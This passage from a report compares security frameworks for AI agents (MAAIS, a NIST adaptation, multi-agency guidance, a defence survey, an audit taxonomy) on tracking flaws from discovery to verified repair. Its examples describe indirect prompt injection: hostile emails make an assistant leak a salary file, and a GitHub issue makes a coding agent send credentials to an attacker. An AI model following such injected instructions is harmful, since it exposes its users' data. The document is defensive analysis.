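|---|---|
| One record follows the flaw through every step | The test results, score, repair and any later incident share an identifier |
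| The flaw's class selects tests and repairs | "Indirect prompt injection" leads to a set of hostile emails and to a check on outgoing mail |
| Severity informs priority | The score helps to decide whether the company restricts the mail tool today or next month |
| Closure needs evidence | Nobody can close the case until a tester has attacked the repaired assistant |
| Incidents feed back | A new leak reopens the case and adds a permanent test |

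A framework can cover the whole process using parts published elsewhere. Its instructions could be to take the class from CWE and the severity from CVSS, as long as they also covered what to do with the results. Requiring one publisher for everything would be unreasonable, since ordinary software security wouldn't meet that requirement either.

### Arora and Hastings's seven layers

Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, present a framework called MAAIS, short for Multilayer Agentic AI Security. It has seven layers:

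1. infrastructure
2. data
3. models
4. agent execution and control
5. accountability and trustworthiness
6. user and access management
7. monitoring and audit

Each layer lists between four and seven controls. The execution layer, for instance, includes a sandbox, policy enforcement and secure connections to tools.

The layers in MAAIS are places to put protection, so they don't correspond to the seven steps of handling a flaw. The company could find most of the repairs it needs in the framework, but it wouldn't learn which control to use for a particular flaw, how urgent the repair is or how to tell whether it worked. Arora and Hastings describe the framework as a detailed step-by-step approach, but they leave clear guidance for each layer to future work.

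The MAAIS paper validates its framework by matching 12 of the attacker's aims in MITRE ATLAS to the framework's layers, and every aim matched at least one layer. The paper calls this exercise preliminary, and nobody tested the framework by attacking a system that used it.

The mapping could also lead the company with the email assistant to look for a fix in the wrong layer. Arora and Hastings assign exfiltration, the transfer of data out of the system, to the data and infrastructure layers. But the salary file leaves through a mail tool the assistant is allowed to use, and the most practical fix is a rule on that tool, which belongs to the execution layer.

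### An adaptation of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's general framework divides the work of managing security risks into six functions. *Securing Agentic AI with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Metin, Karaca and colleagues, 2026) adapts each function to agents. The adaptation has no official status.

| Function | Some of the additions for agents |
|---|---|
| Govern | Limits on behaviour that software can enforce; attention to suppliers of data and other components |
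| Identify | An inventory that includes model weights, training data, memory and tools; tests with agent benchmarks |
| Protect | The fewest tools and permissions that the task allows; sandboxes; checks on plans before the agent acts |
| Detect | Alerts when the agent departs from its normal behaviour; reconstruction of events from logs |
| Respond | Withdrawal of particular tools; isolation of infected agents; coordinated disclosure |
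| Recover | Removal of poisoned memories; return to an earlier version of the model; lessons for the next incident |

This adaptation comes closer to covering the seven steps than MAAIS does. Following it, the company would list the assistant's notes as an asset, test the assistant with a benchmark such as AgentDojo, and clean the notes after an attack. But the adaptation has only one sentence on disclosure, calling for a process that involves everyone in the supply chain. It also has no record format or severity scale. It doesn't explain how to confirm that a memory is clean, so the company could follow all six functions and still not know when to close the case of the false note.

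Metin and colleagues based the adaptation on 30 peer-reviewed papers selected from 337 search results in August 2025. They haven't tested the adaptation in an organisation. They suggest that, after such testing, it could inform an official NIST profile for agents.

### Government guidance

The guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026 is broader than either academic framework. The agencies group risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Their recommended practices cover an agent's design, development, deployment and operation.

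The guidance also weakens the claim by Lazer and colleagues, because it covers all three of their subjects. The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's independence gradually, give practices for each stage of its life, and want a central decision point to check every request while the agent runs. This is a list of recommendations, not a working system, so it falls short of an "integrated stack". But guidance on the three subjects no longer exists only in separate documents.

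The guidance usefully connects some of the steps in handling flaws. The agencies tell operators to use monitoring data to respond quickly, including by patching problems found in logs, and to use test results to improve controls. They also recommend two related methods for analyzing how the parts of a system interact. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is used to find dangerous interactions in a planned or running system, and Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) is used to find the causes of an incident. Using both could help a company compare the failures it expected with those that occurred.

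The agencies don't provide the other connections. They refer readers to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for types of threat. They advise organisations to rank an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but provide no way to rank its flaws. They don't give flaws identifiers or say what evidence would close a case.

The lack of a closure test may reflect the agencies' doubts about testing. They warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and capture real conditions only partly, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They therefore recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Under that advice, the email assistant would never have had access to the salary file. This would prevent the leak more reliably than any of the repairs, but it would also make the assistant much less useful to the company. The agencies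 report no trial of their recommendations.

Singapore's guidance on securing AI agents depends on other documents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that the country's Cyber Security Agency released the final addendum on 17 June 2026, after a public consultation in 2025. The addendum contains voluntary measures and controls for organisations that own agentic systems. The agency intends them to read it with its existing guidelines on securing AI systems and the companion guide. The addendum therefore doesn't cover everything on its own, and the agency doesn't appear to have intended it to.

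In August 2025, NIST proposed control overlays that would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue already has controls for fixing flaws and handling incidents, so overlays could connect more of the process than a list of AI threats can. But a control describes what an organisation should have in place, so the company would still need a separate record to track the salary leak. OWASP's maturity model has a similar limit. It grades an organisation's practices, so a good grade for testing wouldn't show that anyone had fixed this leak.

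### Gaps in defences and benchmarks

A framework can only connect methods that exist, and *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) found that some are scarce. It reviewed 50 papers, 45 of them directly about agent security, and checked 12 defences against ten properties that an agent platform should have. The table shows six of these properties.

| Property | Defences that address it at least partly |
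|---|---|
| Control over tool calls | 11 of 12 |
| Separation of untrusted input | 6 of 12 |
| Containment while the agent runs | 2 of 12 |
| Recovery after an incident | 2 of 12 |
| Checks on where tools come from | 1 of 12 |
| Protection of memory | 0 of 12 |

They also checked ten benchmarks, including AgentDojo, for eight measures other than attack success. Six of the measures appeared in none of the benchmarks. These six include how long a system takes to recover, how quickly revoking a permission contains an attack, and whether investigators can trace each action to its source. The company could therefore use a benchmark to show that hostile emails succeed less often after a repair, but it would have to design its own test of whether it can remove a false note or disable a token in time.

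The results probably understate how well the field as a whole covers memory. The 12 defences didn't include OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, and the ten benchmarks didn't include AgentLAB, which tests memory in two phases. One analyst coded all the papers, so nobody knows how far a second analyst would have agreed. Only ten of the 50 papers had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, which suggests that Metin and colleagues excluded much of the relevant research by requiring peer review.

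Chen and colleagues also show why one flaw may need several repairs. In their example, a coding agent reads a GitHub issue with hidden instructions, opens a file of cloud credentials and sends them to an attacker. An analyst would normally classify this as indirect prompt injection and look for a better filter, but Chen and colleagues identify three earlier failures: nobody had limited the agent to the project's files, nobody had checked the tool server before installing it, and the logs didn't connect the reading of the credentials with the outgoing request.

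Three teams might have to correct those failures. If each opened its own case instead of using a shared record, all three could report success without anyone checking whether the original attack still worked.

Chen and colleagues propose a five-layer design for agent platforms. It starts with separating the user's request from outside text and ends with rules for approving and withdrawing tools. They based it on the research they reviewed, and they say that no deployed system has all five layers yet. The design includes recovery and repair, but not a way to score or number individual flaws.

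### From a named risk to a grade

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, make a related complaint about classifications. At least 74 taxonomies of AI risk exist, and almost all of them stop at the list. Eticas, an auditing organisation, wants a taxonomy entry to lead to a test and a grade. The paper follows one risk, the leaking of personal data, through the whole chain:

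1. The taxonomy entry names the risk and the ways it can occur. In one of these, called disclosure, the model reveals personal data that somebody put into its prompt.
2. A test measures the share of attempts in which the model reveals an email address. For an old version of GPT-4, the share was zero with no encouragement, 51 per cent after the prompt included one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84 per cent after three examples.
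3. A table of thresholds converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5.
4. The worst severity determines the grade, here an E on a scale from A to E. A "systemic" label records that more than one test found a serious problem.

This meets part of the second condition, because the risk's class determines the test. It also corrects a weakness of AIVSS, whose formula leaves out how often an attack succeeds. But the chain ends at the grade, without selecting a repair or specifying what result would close the finding, although an auditor could repeat the same test after a repair.

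The grade also depends on how hard the tester tries. An auditor who stopped after the first test would have recorded a severity of 1 for the same model. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the attack and report the worst result, because an average would hide it.

Thresholds based on rates suit some flaws better than others. For disclosure, the highest severity starts at a rate of 60 per cent. An attack on the email assistant that worked 5 per cent of the time would fall far below that, even though an attacker can keep trying. Galdon Clavell and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that one leak of identifying data may justify a higher severity in a regulated setting.

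The example is also limited because it uses published results for a model without tools, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the thresholds a first attempt. Eticas keeps most of its other thresholds private, so outsiders can check the method on this risk but not on the full taxonomy of 70 risks.

### Coverage of the seven steps

The table shows how far each framework covers the steps a company takes, from mapping an agent to monitoring it. "Yes" means the framework gives enough direction to start the step. "Partly" means it names the task without explaining how to do it, or covers only some of it. These ratings are judgements, and another reader might change a few of them.

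| Step | Arora and Hastings | Metin and colleagues | Six agencies | Chen and colleagues | Eticas audit chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map the system | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Test it | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Classify the flaw | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Score its severity | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Record and disclose it | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
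| Repair it and check | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The four broader frameworks are strongest at the beginning and end of the process and weakest at scoring, recording and checking repairs, the steps that link the person who found a flaw to the person who has to fix it. The audit chain is stronger in the middle but stops before the repair.

Even combined, the five frameworks do not provide a full method for recording a flaw or verifying its repair. None meets the first condition, that a single record follow the flaw throughout the process, or the fourth, that closing the flaw depend on evidence. Several call for learning from incidents, but none requires a company to reopen the old case and add a test.

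### Whether separate frameworks are enough

The comparison may seem unfair, because ordinary software security doesn't have one framework either. It uses separate systems linked by shared identifiers. A CVE record can contain a CWE type, a CVSS score and a link to the supplier's advisory, so a company can move between these systems without a single manual for the whole process. The six agencies make a similar argument when they advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks.

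Testing can also cover several steps when there is code to repair. Lazer and colleagues describe BountyBench, which measures how well AI agents detect, exploit and patch known flaws in open-source projects. The flaws are in ordinary software, not in the agents, so there is specific code to patch and retest.

The comparison with ordinary software is convincing for defects in the harness, such as the one in Cursor, which can get a CVE identifier and a patch. It is much weaker when a model follows instructions in a stranger's email, because CVE identifiers, CWE entries and version numbers fit that kind of flaw poorly. The approach used for other software could also work for agents, but flaws of this second kind lack the shared identifiers they need more than other flaws do.

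Another possible answer is a crosswalk, which matches the entries of one framework to those of another. A crosswalk from AIVSS to AIUC-1, a standard that lists controls for AI agents, would let a company move from a scored risk to controls that might reduce it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match their entry on leaked personal data to seven frameworks, including AIUC-1's control on the same subject. They grade four of the matches as exact, two as close and one as narrow. The narrow match is to a provision of the EU's AI Act, so a good test result would be relevant to the law but would not show that the company complies with it.

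When a new version of the taxonomy broadened and renamed the entry, the old identifier still pointed to it, and each audit records the version it used. Keeping old identifiers working and recording versions would also help with MITRE ATLAS, since its techniques change often.

A crosswalk's result still depends on the category chosen at the start. The salary leak fits more than one of OWASP's agentic categories, and each might lead to different controls. Errors also accumulate when crosswalks are used in sequence. If a company used three in a row, and each independently gave the right entry 80 per cent of the time, the final entry would be right only about half the time.

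Even a perfect crosswalk connects types of flaw, not individual cases. The company could use it to learn that a check on outgoing mail guards against data leaks, but not to find out whether its own check works or whether last month's leak has returned. Crosswalks could therefore satisfy the second condition and help with the third, but they can't replace the record, the evidence for closure or the feedback from incidents.

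A more sceptical reply is that people who report a gap often have their own solution to offer. Arora and Hastings, Metin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Eticas all criticise existing work and then present their own framework or method. Eticas also has a business interest, since it conducts audits. This is a good reason to check their claims, which is fairly easy because readers can look up whether a framework specifies the evidence needed to close a case.

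Some critics have less to gain. Lazer and colleagues don't propose a framework of their own, and the six agencies, which have no product to sell, also report immature standards and gaps in security tools. But one of the agencies' complaints is partly out of date. They say existing frameworks, such as OWASP's list for language models, concentrate on the models, yet their own reading list includes OWASP's newer list for agents.

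The incentive to publish new frameworks creates extra work, because each framework has its own layers or categories that somebody then has to match to the others. A company that already uses OWASP's categories gains little from a new set unless the new framework also provides a missing connection, as the Eticas chain does between a category and a test.

### The claim in December 2026

None of these frameworks tracks a flaw in an agent from discovery to verified repair in a single record, with evidence for closing it and a way to feed later incidents back into the process. The US agencies' Key Practices connect an incident to a repair and a record of the remaining risk, but they don't provide the earlier classification and scoring. The comparison covers the broadest candidates, not all 74 taxonomies, so a less prominent framework could still cover the whole process.

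How much this matters depends on the flaw and on who has to handle it. The existing systems for software flaws are adequate for a missing permission check in the search tool. For the salary leak in an assistant built for one company, the gap is inconvenient but manageable, because the company can keep its own case record and write its own rules for retesting and reopening.

The gap is most serious when a supplier sells the same assistant to hundreds of customers. One customer may have measured how often an attack works, another may have found that it works again after the model changes, and the supplier may have tested a fix that neither has seen. Without a shared record of these results, each customer has to repeat the work or trust the supplier that the flaw is fixed.
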